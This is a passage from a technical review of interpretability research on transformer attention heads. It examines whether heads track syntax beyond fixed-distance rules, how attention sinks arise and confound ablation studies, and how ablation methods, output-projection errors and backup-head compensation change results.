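Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) addressed a different shortcut, in which a head links words merely because they often occur together. In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, they ranked the heads of BERT and RoBERTa on subjects, objects, noun modifiers, adverbs and coreference, then lowered the rank of heads that also scored well on two kinds of control data.

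The first control, random word substitution, changes the form of one of the two words, turning "members introduced legislation" into "members introduction legislation". The topic and word positions stay the same, but the grammar breaks. A head that still links the pair may be relying on word association or distance, so this control should also penalise fixed-distance heads, although Ma and colleagues did not design it to do so. It could wrongly penalise some grammar heads too, because a sentence with one wrong word form keeps most of its structure.

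The second control, random label matching, leaves the sentence intact but labels an unrelated pair of words as, say, verb and subject. It lowers the scores of heads that link common word pairs whether or not grammar connects them. It barely lowers the score of a fixed-distance head, because such a head seldom attends to a randomly chosen word and so scores low on this control.

Without the controls, BERT's five top-ranked heads had the right word among their three largest weights in an average of 68% of broken cases, but only 54% of correct ones. With both controls, the newly chosen heads scored 53% on broken sentences and 55% on correct ones, so they barely distinguished the two. The controls worked better in RoBERTa, where the heads scored 47% on broken sentences and 57% on correct ones.

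In another test, they replaced one word of each pair with a word of the same class that rarely occurs with the other. No positions changed, so a fixed-distance head should have scored as before. But the average score for BERT's original top heads fell from 54% to 41%, so at least some of those heads were responding to the words, not only to distance.

Ma and colleagues also ranked the heads separately for pairs one or two tokens apart, three to five apart, and further apart, and for different sentence lengths and numbers of clauses. Correlations between the rankings were 0.75 to 0.96 with both controls, against 0.22 to 0.38 without them. A head tied to one distance should drop in the ranking when the distance changes, so this agreement suggests that the high-ranked heads are not tied to one distance. The agreement may be partly artificial, though, if the same penalties went into every ranking.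 Ma and colleagues give no fixed-distance baseline, so their results can't show for which relations the heads do better than a fixed-distance rule. Probes have a similar difficulty, since *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that their accuracy on a relation also depends on distance.

### Multi-step paths in newer models

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, looked for heads that track grammar in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. In "He sat on the chair", their annotation scheme links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". They scored heads on single links and also on two-step paths, such as the one from "sat" to "on". Heads often did better on such two-step paths than on the single link from "sat" to "chair".

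They ranked heads by how often the later word of a pair gave its largest attention weight to the earlier one. In the main experiment, they tested the top 10% for the single link, the top 10% for the two-step path, and the two sets combined. They flattened these heads' attention by keeping the weight on the first token and spreading the rest evenly over the other available tokens.

Flattening the single-link and two-step heads lowered the models' scores on two tests. BLiMP checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and LAMBADA measures how well it predicts the last word of a passage when that requires wider context. In GPT-2 XL, scores fell by 1.35 points on BLiMP and 4.70 on LAMBADA with the single-link heads flattened, by 4.81 and 25.17 with the two-step heads flattened, and by 7.11 and 32.99 with both sets flattened.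 Flattening random heads did less harm, although the difference was weaker for Llama on LAMBADA.

The ranking had no fixed-distance baseline, but one can recover part of it from the paper's counts of pairs with and without adjacent words. The first column of figures below shows how often a rule of "attend one word back" would be right, and the others show the best head in each model:

| Two-step path | Example | One word back | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
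|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to preposition | "**sat** **on** the chair" | 47.7% | 71.1% | 69.5% | 62.6% |
| First item to conjunction | "**tea** **and** coffee" | 41.9% | 45.6% | 51.9% | 48.5% |
| Noun to preposition | "a **book** **of** poems" | 85.2% | 76.4% | 82.9% | 78.8% |

For the path from noun to preposition, the fixed-distance rule beats the best head in all three models. The older annotation scheme that Clark and colleagues used treats "sat on" and "book of" each as a single link, labelled as a preposition relation. For that relation, choosing the previous word was also a strong rule, and BERT's best head beat it by only 4.9 points.

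To test whether the heads were just attending to the previous word, Sashida and colleagues scored them again without adjacent pairs. The best heads still found 49% to 57% of the remaining verb-to-preposition pairs, which the researchers took as evidence against that explanation. But a rule that always picks the word two back might do well on those pairs, and the paper doesn't report how often it would. The new scores also don't affect the ablation, because the researchers chose which heads to flatten from rankings that included adjacent pairs, so those heads could include some that mostly attend to the previous word.

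Flattening would also harm a purely positional head. In Thornton's tests, a uniform pattern did great damage even to heads whose attention hardly had to respond to the words. The random heads in the 2026 study are not a sufficient control, because they may attend to nearby words less often than the selected heads. A fairer comparison would flatten heads that attend to equally close words but score poorly on the path. Without that comparison, the ablation shows that the selected heads matter but does not rule out distance as the reason.

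### Which relations exceed distance

The evidence that heads do better than a fixed-distance rule is strongest for objects, determiners, passive auxiliaries and nouns after prepositions. BERT's best heads for these relations beat the baseline by more than any fixed distance could explain, and the same is true of heads in translation models for objects. These heads could still be attending to the nearest word of the right class.

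Subject heads also exceed the baseline in every model tested, though by a smaller margin. It is less clear whether models depend on them. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that intervening on heads that link subjects and verbs had only a marginally larger effect than intervening on random heads. The effect was significantly larger than for random heads on a measure based on all the model's next-word probabilities.

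Distance could account for most of what the best heads get right on adjectives and adverbs, and for nearly all of it in RoBERTa. Clark and colleagues found that heads had no meaningful advantage on noun compounds over attending to the next word. In newer models, the two-step path from verb to preposition beats the previous-word rule by 15 to 23 points, and the path from first item to conjunction beats it by 4 to 10. The path from noun to preposition does not beat it.

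## What does attention to the first token do to ablation results?

When Sashida and colleagues flattened attention in their grammar experiments, they kept each head's weight on the first token unchanged. That token is usually an attention sink, meaning it draws much of a head's attention regardless of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the largest Llama 3.1 model puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token in a typical prompt. Sinks complicate ablation because a head attending to one may contribute nothing on the test data, and removing whatever creates the sink can disturb many heads at once.

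### How a head can do almost nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. If it spreads its attention evenly, it adds the average of all the tokens' value vectors (the vectors it copies from them) to the residual stream. It can avoid this by attending to a token with a small value vector.

The first token is well suited to receiving attention because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it and keeps its own vector from depending on those tokens.

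For example, suppose a head's value vectors have length 0.1 at the first token and length 1 at every other token. If the head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, its output vector has length at most 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145, compared with 1 if it put all its attention on a single later token.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, a special token that many models place before the text. The head's value vector is smallest at the start marker and largest at the apostrophe, so its output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise. Researchers call a head idle or dormant while it attends to a sink such as the start marker.

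Attention sinks could also explain why seven of Thornton's heads in GPT-2 Small worked just as well with their average attention pattern but badly with a uniform one. If a head attends mostly to the first token, the average pattern preserves that, while a uniform pattern makes the head write at every token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token becomes a sink in Llama and Qwen models:

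1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector in a consistent direction.
2. One or two early feed-forward blocks respond to that direction by adding extremely large values in a few dimensions.
3. Later layers rescale each vector before computing keys. The few large values dominate the rescaled vector, and most of the differences between words disappear.
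4. The first token's key is therefore almost the same in every text, and heads can learn queries that match it.

In all seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items developed these large activations in first position, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Activations this large are not essential for attention sinks, though. In one 7-billion-parameter model trained with a different normalisation, the largest activation was 92, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, yet 42% of heads still had a sink, compared with 46%.

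### Why models learn sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. They derive an upper bound on how much a change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound is a sum over every path between the two tokens through the layers, and each path contributes the product of its attention weights. A path that crosses between tokens in three layers, with a weight of 0.5 each time, contributes 0.125. If sinks take up most of the attention and leave a weight of only 0.1 at each step, the path contributes 0.001.

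If this account is right, larger models should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In another test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model when the prompt had no start marker. That result is weaker evidence, because a model that relies on the marker may malfunction without it.

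Sun and colleagues instead see sinks as a way of switching heads off, especially when the next word depends mainly on nearby text. They trained models in which each head had an explicit switch, a multiplier computed from the current token's vector that could shrink the head's output. The share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 6.4%, and perplexity did not change. This also fits the over-mixing account, since shrinking a head's output reduces mixing.

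The two papers disagree more clearly about long texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with a training length of 128 tokens but many at longer lengths. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the maximum length made little difference, with sinks in 42% of heads at 256 tokens and 46% at 4,096. But when they trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the share fell to 13% without worsening perplexity. That result counts against the claim that models need sinks to handle long texts, although differences in model size and training data could account for some of the disagreement between the papers.

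### An idle head can look useless

Ablating Gemma's apostrophe head on text without apostrophes removes a vector that was already close to zero. Performance barely changes, so a researcher may conclude that the head has no function.

The largest test of this kind comes from Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They gave every head a sink score, the average weight that the T tokens of a text put on the first one:

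S = (a₁₁ + a₂₁ + … + a_T1) / T

They then set one head at a time to zero in Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024) and Qwen3-4B (1,152), and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Removing a head with a high sink score consistently left accuracy close to the intact model's. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and occasionally lowered accuracy, most noticeably in Gemma.

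However, removing heads with low sink scores from the early layers of Gemma and Qwen also had little effect, so a low score did not mean that a head was important. Llama's early layers had higher scores, but removing heads there sometimes reduced accuracy. Sok and colleagues therefore consider the score a reliable sign of redundancy only in deeper layers.

They also removed many heads at once, which gives some indication of whether heads that are idle on MMLU are idle elsewhere. They ranked heads by their sink scores on MMLU and removed the top 12.5%, sparing the first and last layers. The table gives accuracy before and after on MMLU, on school maths problems (GSM8K), on programming tasks (HumanEval) and on factual questions (TriviaQA):

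| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.7% → 59.4% | 39.2% → 26.3% | 34.8% → 34.1% | 60.5% → 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% → 63.4% | 49.1% → 44.5% | 36.6% → 32.9% | 70.4% → 63.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1% → 69.0% | 86.1% → 31.7% | 75.0% → 54.3% | 44.2% → 37.6% |

Qwen lost about 1 point on MMLU and 54 on GSM8K. Judging by MMLU alone, one would have called these heads redundant.

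The GSM8K result does not show that the removed heads specialise in arithmetic. Small errors can accumulate over the many steps of a maths answer, whereas a multiple-choice answer takes only one step. GSM8K scores also seem fragile in general, because two other methods of choosing what to remove left Qwen with even lower scores, 18.8% and 1.7%. Measuring the heads' sink scores on the maths problems themselves could show whether they are active during arithmetic.

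### Similar sink scores, opposite effects

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) dispute the idea that a high sink score means a head is redundant. They removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text, and tested it on AVHBench. This benchmark checks whether a model wrongly reports seeing something because of the audio, or hearing something because of the video.

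Head 10 in layer 24 had a sink score of 0.776, and removing it lowered the overall result by 3.91 points. Head 3 in layer 15 had nearly the same score, 0.755, but removing it raised the result by 1.36 points. Yoo and colleagues list six such heads, and removal lowered the result for three of them, including the head with the highest score of all, 0.877, and raised it for the rest.

These effects may be only about half as large as they look, because the overall changes match the sum of the changes on the benchmark's two parts rather than their average. The six heads were also selected from the several hundred in the model, and chance alone would produce some gains and some losses. These examples are enough to reject the rule that heads with high sink scores never matter, but they don't show how often the rule fails.

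A head with a high sink score could matter in at least two ways. First, the score is an average across positions. The first token always gives itself a weight of 1. On a ten-token text, one head might put 0.78 of its weight on the first token at each of the other nine positions. Another might put all its weight there at seven of those positions and none at the other two. Both score about 0.8, but the second head is fully active at two positions, and those could be the ones that determine the answer.

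Second, a small value vector can still have an effect. Yoo and colleagues split a head's output into a part copied from the sink and a part copied from all other tokens. If most tokens attend strongly to the sink, the first part adds nearly the same vector to each of them, and later layers may have learned to rely on it. Setting the head's output to zero removes this nearly constant vector along with anything the head adds in response to the text. Replacing the output with its average would largely preserve the constant, which is one reason the choice of ablation method matters.

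Sink scores also depend on text length, because the average includes the first token's attention to itself and early tokens have few others to attend to. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score 0.31 on a nine-token sentence but 0.05 on a 100-token text. A common threshold for a sink is 0.3, so on very short sentences this head would count as having a sink even though it has no preference for the first token.

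### A component that forms the sink can look essential

Removing a head that attends mostly to the first token may do little, but removing a component that makes the first token a sink could disrupt every head that uses that sink. Heads that had been adding almost nothing would start copying from ordinary tokens, and performance could suffer on many tasks. A researcher who tested only subject-finding might then conclude that the component specialises in finding subjects. This is the general-support problem from the first section, with sinks as a specific cause.

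The component can be a feed-forward neuron rather than an attention head. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a single feed-forward neuron responds to the mark by adding very large values to the token's vector. Setting this neuron to zero made the vector much smaller.

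Removing the sink in other ways can make a model much worse at predicting text in general. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start marker always in first position, and 91% of its heads had a sink. When they left out the marker at test time, only 0.05% of heads had one, and the model's average loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%. However, the experiment changed the input and did not ablate a component.

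Yoo and colleagues instead changed the model's internal activations, setting the largest number in each of the sink's key vectors to zero. This removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on two video question-answering benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. In a second model, SALMONN2+, it fell from 56.7% to 51.1% and from 51.7% to 37.8%. These losses are consistent with the sink supporting more than one narrow ability, although both benchmarks involve video.

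The evidence that a sink-forming component would look essential to every task is indirect, because neither experiment ablated one such component and compared the damage across unrelated tasks. Researchers can check for this effect by measuring how much attention the other heads give the first token before and after an ablation. If that attention collapses, the lost ability may not be specific to the removed component. Sun and colleagues' models with explicit switches show that a network can predict text equally well with few sinks, so this kind of damage shows what a particular trained model depends on, not what the task requires.

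### What a strong weight on the first word means

An attention map can suggest that a head is responding to the content of the first word when it is responding only to the word's position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, separated the effects of content and position in GPT-2 Small. They used 300 texts, split equally among ordinary language, maths problems and computer code, and cut each to 40 tokens. They counted attention only from tokens in the second half of each text, because early tokens have few others to attend to, which inflates the attention they give the first token.

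In layers 4 to 11, these later tokens gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average. GPT-2 adds a word embedding and a position vector at each token, so Ran-Milo and colleagues could change one without the other:

| Change at the first token | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set its word embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Replace its position vector with that of the second token | 1.7% |

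Removing the first token's word made almost no difference to the attention sink, while changing its position vector nearly eliminated it. The first feed-forward block turns this vector into a strong signal, and a fixed term in each head's query responds to that signal. Models without that term, or without position vectors, also develop sinks, so this circuit is specific to GPT-2 and similar models.

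A sink on the first word can also produce false evidence of grammar tracking. Consider three sentences:

- "She ate."
- "She quickly ate."
- "She very quickly ate."

If there is no start marker, a head that always attends to the first token will attend from "ate" to "She" in all three examples, and so will find the subject every time. The best fixed-distance rule, the baseline from the previous section, finds it in only one of the three because the distance from verb to subject varies. The head would therefore beat that baseline by a wide margin without tracking subjects. Studies of subject heads should also compare these heads with a rule that always picks the first word.

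Ablation would probably show that this head does not find subjects, because its value vector is small, so removing it should have little effect on subject-finding. Adding "Yesterday" at the front would show this too, since the sink would move to the new first word.

### Filtering out sink heads

Researchers sometimes discard sink heads before looking for the heads that carry out a task. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which studies how Pythia models suddenly learn abilities such as copying a string. They compared the first saved version of a model that gave the right answer with the version saved just before it. In the earlier version, they replaced the heads' attention patterns one at a time with those from the later version, and ranked each head by how much this raised the probability of the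 right answer.

Many of the top heads were sinks. A plausible reason is that the earlier version of such a head spread its attention widely and added irrelevant information. Moving its attention to the first token would stop it from adding that information, making the right answer more likely even though the head had learned nothing about copying. The head's real effect on the answer would therefore not be evidence that it specialises in copying.

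Baherwani and colleagues first considered discarding heads in which every token's largest attention weight was on the first position. This rule missed heads that were still turning into sinks. They therefore discarded a head if the weight on the first position rose between the two versions for every token in the prompt. The rule must exclude the first token, whose weight on itself is always 1 and so cannot rise.

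The filter seems to have removed roughly 30% to 70% of the 384 heads in the model with 410 million parameters, depending on the training run. Baherwani and colleagues checked how consistent their results were by comparing the top 16 heads on different prompts, and they reported the overlap expected by chance. That overlap is 16 / (2N − 16) if N heads remain after filtering, so their chance values for this model imply that N was between about 120 and 270.

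Some of the discarded heads could have had real functions. Suppose that a head's attention from the last token of the prompt changes as follows:

| Version of the model | First token | Relevant token | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Later | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The head now gives the relevant token three times as much weight, but its weight on the first token has also risen. If that weight rises at all the other tokens too, because the head is learning to attend to the first token when nothing else is relevant, the filter discards the head. A fully trained version of the head might pass the filter, since its weight on the first token would drop whenever a relevant token was present. The filter could also discard a head that attends to the first token for its content, such as a name at the start of the prompt.

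The rule is also lenient because it keeps a head if even one token's weight on the first position falls. Longer prompts have more tokens, so the same head could pass the filter on a long prompt and fail it on a short one.

Baherwani and colleagues still found heads that matter after applying the filter. When they gave the earlier model the remaining heads' later attention patterns, it recovered most of the improvement. This shows that those patterns were largely sufficient, but not that the discarded heads had no role in the task. It would be safer to label likely sinks and keep them in the analysis, then test them with different first words and on texts where they might be active.

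### Sinks elsewhere in the text

Sink scores and filters that cover only the first position miss sinks elsewhere. Yona and colleagues found that in Llama 2, long runs of one repeated word, such as "the", attract about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

The first attention layer produces almost the same output for a long run of one repeated word as for that word alone at the start of the input. Llama 2's rotary encoding does not change the value vectors that heads copy, so every "the" supplies the same value vector in the first layer. If 500 copies follow five other tokens, a head that attends evenly puts 99% of its weight on the copies, and its output is almost the same as if "the" were the only token. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run grows, the vector at its last token converges to the vector the word would have alone in first position. The neuron that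 amplifies the first token therefore also responds to the repeated words, and setting it to zero reduced the size of the vectors for both.

The proof covers models that encode position only in queries and keys, so it does not apply to GPT-2, where position vectors are part of what heads copy. In models like Llama, the sink mechanism responds to any token whose early attention output looks as if the token attended only to itself. The first token always meets this condition, but others can too. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can become sinks because, in some early heads, they attend mainly to themselves. A head that uses a full stop as its sink would get a low score for attention to the first token, and on an attention map it might look like a head that tracks sentence boundaries.

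## Does the method of removal change what a head appears to do?

The choice between zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean matters for position as well as for attention sinks. Some ablation methods remove positional information along with content and others leave it in place, so the same head can look important under one method and irrelevant under another.

### Five methods and what they leave in place

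- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros.
- Overall mean ablation replaces it with one average, taken over many texts and all positions.
- Position-specific mean ablation uses a separate average for each position.
- Resampling uses the head's output at the same position in another text. This is activation patching used as a form of removal.
- Forced uniform attention keeps the head but makes it attend equally to every available token.

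Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 10 ± 1 at position A and 2 ± 1 at position B. Only the ± 1 depends on the words, and the rest depends on position.

| Method | Replacement at A | Change at A | Change at B | Position survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 or 11 | 1 or 3 | No |
| Overall mean | 6 | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 | No |
| Position-specific mean | 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Resampling | 9 or 11 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | Yes |

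Only replacing a head's output with its position-specific mean removes exactly the part that depends on content. Resampling also preserves position, but it swaps one piece of content for another, so it has no effect if the two pieces are the same. The table omits uniform attention because its effect depends on which tokens the head copies.

The head's output is the sum of an overall average (6), a positional part (plus or minus 4) and a content part (plus or minus 1). Averaged over both positions, the squared change from zeroing the output is 36 + 16 + 1 = 53. Replacing the output with its overall mean reduces this to 16 + 1 = 17, and replacing it with the mean for each position reduces it to 1. Zeroing this head could therefore greatly harm the model's performance even if later layers never used the content part.

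*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when models learn to reason, similarly separates a head's average output from the part that varies with the input. It used zero ablation because replacing outputs with the averages its researchers tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Much of the damage from zeroing may have come from removing the average output, although the averages could also have been poorly chosen. The paper treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

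A position-specific mean works only if a position has the same role in every text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their sentences came from 15 templates, and the fifth token could be a name in one template and a verb in another, so they averaged each head's output only over sentences from the same template.

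They also had to choose what to count as content. If they had averaged over the test sentences themselves, the average would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every test sentence. They averaged over sentences with three different names instead, which removed that information but kept the grammar.

Replacing a head's output with an average, even a well-chosen one, does not show whether the head *attends* by position. In "The dog barked", a head that always attends to token 2 and a head that attends to the subject both attend to "dog". The replacement removes "dog" from the output of either head, so the two ablations look the same.

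### How much the choice matters in practice

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the method of removal can change the result, using a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program. At each token, the model outputs the share of characters so far that were "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only positional information. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so the connection appears essential. Resampling it from another text makes it appear irrelevant, because the positional information is the same in every text.

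This had made an earlier evaluation of three automated methods for finding circuits misleading. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the evaluation scored them against the connections needed under zero ablation, so all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. All three could recover the circuit perfectly when scored against the connections needed under resampling.

Miller and colleagues also retested the circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small. The test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the score gap between the right and wrong names remains. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Resampling gave systematically lower results than averaging, and some combinations of choices about how to run the test gave results above 100% or below 0%. The result also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.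 It depended partly on word order too, and was higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first.

Sometimes the method makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3% when averages did, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that uniform attention and an average attention pattern led to the same conclusions in 180 models with two or three layers. A result that holds under several methods is easier to trust, but methods that agree in one model may disagree in another. In Thornton's tests on GPT-2 Small, a uniform pattern did far more harm than an average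 one.

### Masking every score does not silence a head

To stop a token from attending to later ones, models replace the later tokens' scores with a large negative number, such as −10¹⁰, before the softmax turns scores into weights (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026). The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the later tokens get no weight. According to a derivation in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026), this is equivalent to deleting the masked weights and rescaling the others to sum to 1.

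It might seem that giving *every* score a large negative value would leave the head with no attention at all. But if n tokens are available and each has a score of −C, the weight on each one is

exp(−C) / (n × exp(−C)) = 1/n

The large number cancels, because only differences between scores matter. The head attends equally to all n tokens and writes the average of their value vectors. Using minus infinity doesn't help, since the formula then becomes 0/0.

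Uniform attention removes a head's preference for particular positions and words, but the head still copies content. In "The dog barked", "dog" gets a third of the head's attention, so a probe might still find the subject in its output. In a 30-token text, "dog" would get only a thirtieth. Some positional information also survives, because the head averages over more tokens at later positions.

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure as masking in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. They studied retrieval heads, which attend to a word in the text as the model copies it, and "retrieval-transition" heads, which do the same as the model outputs a translation of the word. To ablate a head, they set all its attention scores to −10⁹, and they state that the attention weights then approach zero. If the code matches this description, the weights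 became equal instead. The paper attributes the procedure to an earlier study of retrieval heads, so other papers may have the same problem.

With 25 heads masked in Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on maths problems in four languages changed as follows:

| Heads masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| Random | 52.0% |
| Retrieval | 38.9% |
| Retrieval-transition | 6.7% |

These differences are large, and the random heads went through the same procedure, so the choice of heads clearly matters. It is less clear whether the model needs the retrieval-transition heads' normal output. Flattening the attention of a head that had relied on an attention sink could disrupt the model more than silencing the head would, so the random heads are a fair comparison only if their attention was about as concentrated before flattening. Repeating the test with the heads' outputs set to zero or to an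 average would show how much of the collapse came from the flattening.

Other papers apply uniform attention deliberately. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) sets the scores to zero and explains that this spreads attention equally. It changes the scores only at the tokens under study, so the head works normally elsewhere. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) also makes attention uniform but calls the procedure mean ablation, although it averages over the tokens of the current text, not other texts. The name alone may not identify the method, so readers have to check the formula.

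*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), an early study of head ablation, removed a head by multiplying its output by zero.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one vector and multiplies that vector by a matrix called the output projection. Each number that leaves the block can therefore depend on every head. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero that head's output before the projection.

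For example, suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the projection turns these into their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Setting the first head's output to 0 before the projection removes the head and gives 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives 0 and 2, and the 2 still includes the first head's output because it is 3 − 1.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this mistake in an existing program and measured its consequences in GPT-2 Small. The model was given a copying task: it saw four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in both ways and recorded how much the log-probability of the right word fell.

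The two sets of results were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. A researcher using the faulty program would have attributed functions to the wrong heads, regardless of the test data. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids the mistake by zeroing the head's numbers at the input to the projection, at every token.

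### When accuracy has no room to move

Huang also measured accuracy. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, so if ablating a head harmed copying, it would appear to leave arithmetic untouched, and the head would look specialised for copying.

Accuracy near 100% can hide a fall in the probability of the right word, because it counts only the model's first choice. If that probability falls from 90% to 40% and no other word exceeds 30%, the answer is still correct. The log-probability of the right answer does show this fall. On copying, it averaged −0.83, or a typical probability of about 44%, even though the model's first choice was nearly always right.

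Log-probability can also fall on the additions, where it averaged −7.44, a probability of about 0.06%. But the model can't do these sums, so a lower probability for the right number may have nothing to do with arithmetic. The ablation might have made numbers in general less likely. A comparison task that the model can partly do would be more informative.

### Held-out controls and a specificity result that weakened

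If a researcher picks the five heads with the largest effects out of 144, some of those effects will probably be large partly by chance on the examples used. Huang therefore chose the heads on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on 100 others. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets were very similar, with a correlation of 0.974.

On the new examples, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. The average effect was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets, and no set had an effect as large as that of the chosen five. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also uses layer-matched controls, because the heads it studies are more common in late layers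 than heads sampled at random from the whole model would be.

The controls show that these five heads matter more for copying than other heads do, but not that they specialise in it. To test that, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the additions from its effect on copying:

| Run | Effect on copying minus effect on additions | p-value against random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 200 examples per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
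| GPT-2 Small, 500 examples per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 examples per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

In the first run, removing the heads had an average effect of 0.412 on copying, which was 0.139 more than its effect on addition. Removing the same heads therefore lowered the log-probability of the right sum by 0.273, about two thirds as much. This weak result faded in the larger run, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting. The DistilGPT2 result is much stronger, but it also relies on a comparison task that the model can't do.

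None of these controls tests for position. In the copying task, the answer is always the fourth word and always the same distance from the end of the prompt. A head that attends at that distance would help on every example, including the new ones, and would help more than random heads from its own layer. One of the five heads, 0.10, is a duplicate-token head whose positional kernel favours nearby tokens. Huang doesn't claim to know what the heads compute. Huang also used only zero ablation, so the measured effects may also include damage from removing the constant and positional parts of the heads' outputs.

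### Compensation

Even a correct ablation can understate a head's role if other components make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small, where some heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, the name was copied by others that had done little before, which they called backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this for one backup head, 10.6. Its direct contribution to the score gap between the right and wrong names rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main name movers were removed. The contribution of a random comparison head stayed near zero.

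Compensation can also hide a positional confound. Suppose one head always attends to token 2, another attends to the subject, and either is enough for the model to answer "Who did it?" after "The dog barked". The subject here is token 2, so removing either head alone does no harm and both look useless. After "Yesterday the dog barked", only the second head attends to "dog", and removing it makes the model fail.

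*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Because the bottle breaks with or without her throw, comparing the two cases suggests that the throw made no difference. The comparison gives a different result if one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, because the bottle then survives without her throw.

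In a model, the equivalent is to hold the later components fixed while changing the earlier one:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Replace the outputs of the heads under study with those from another prompt.
3. Keep some or all of the later heads at their saved outputs, so that they can't respond to the change.
4. Measure how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one falls.

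Since researchers rarely know which heads are backups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices of heads to change and heads to hold fixed. This reverses the ranking in GPT-2 Small:

| Heads | Effect with all other heads free to respond | Effect averaged over sets, with later heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|
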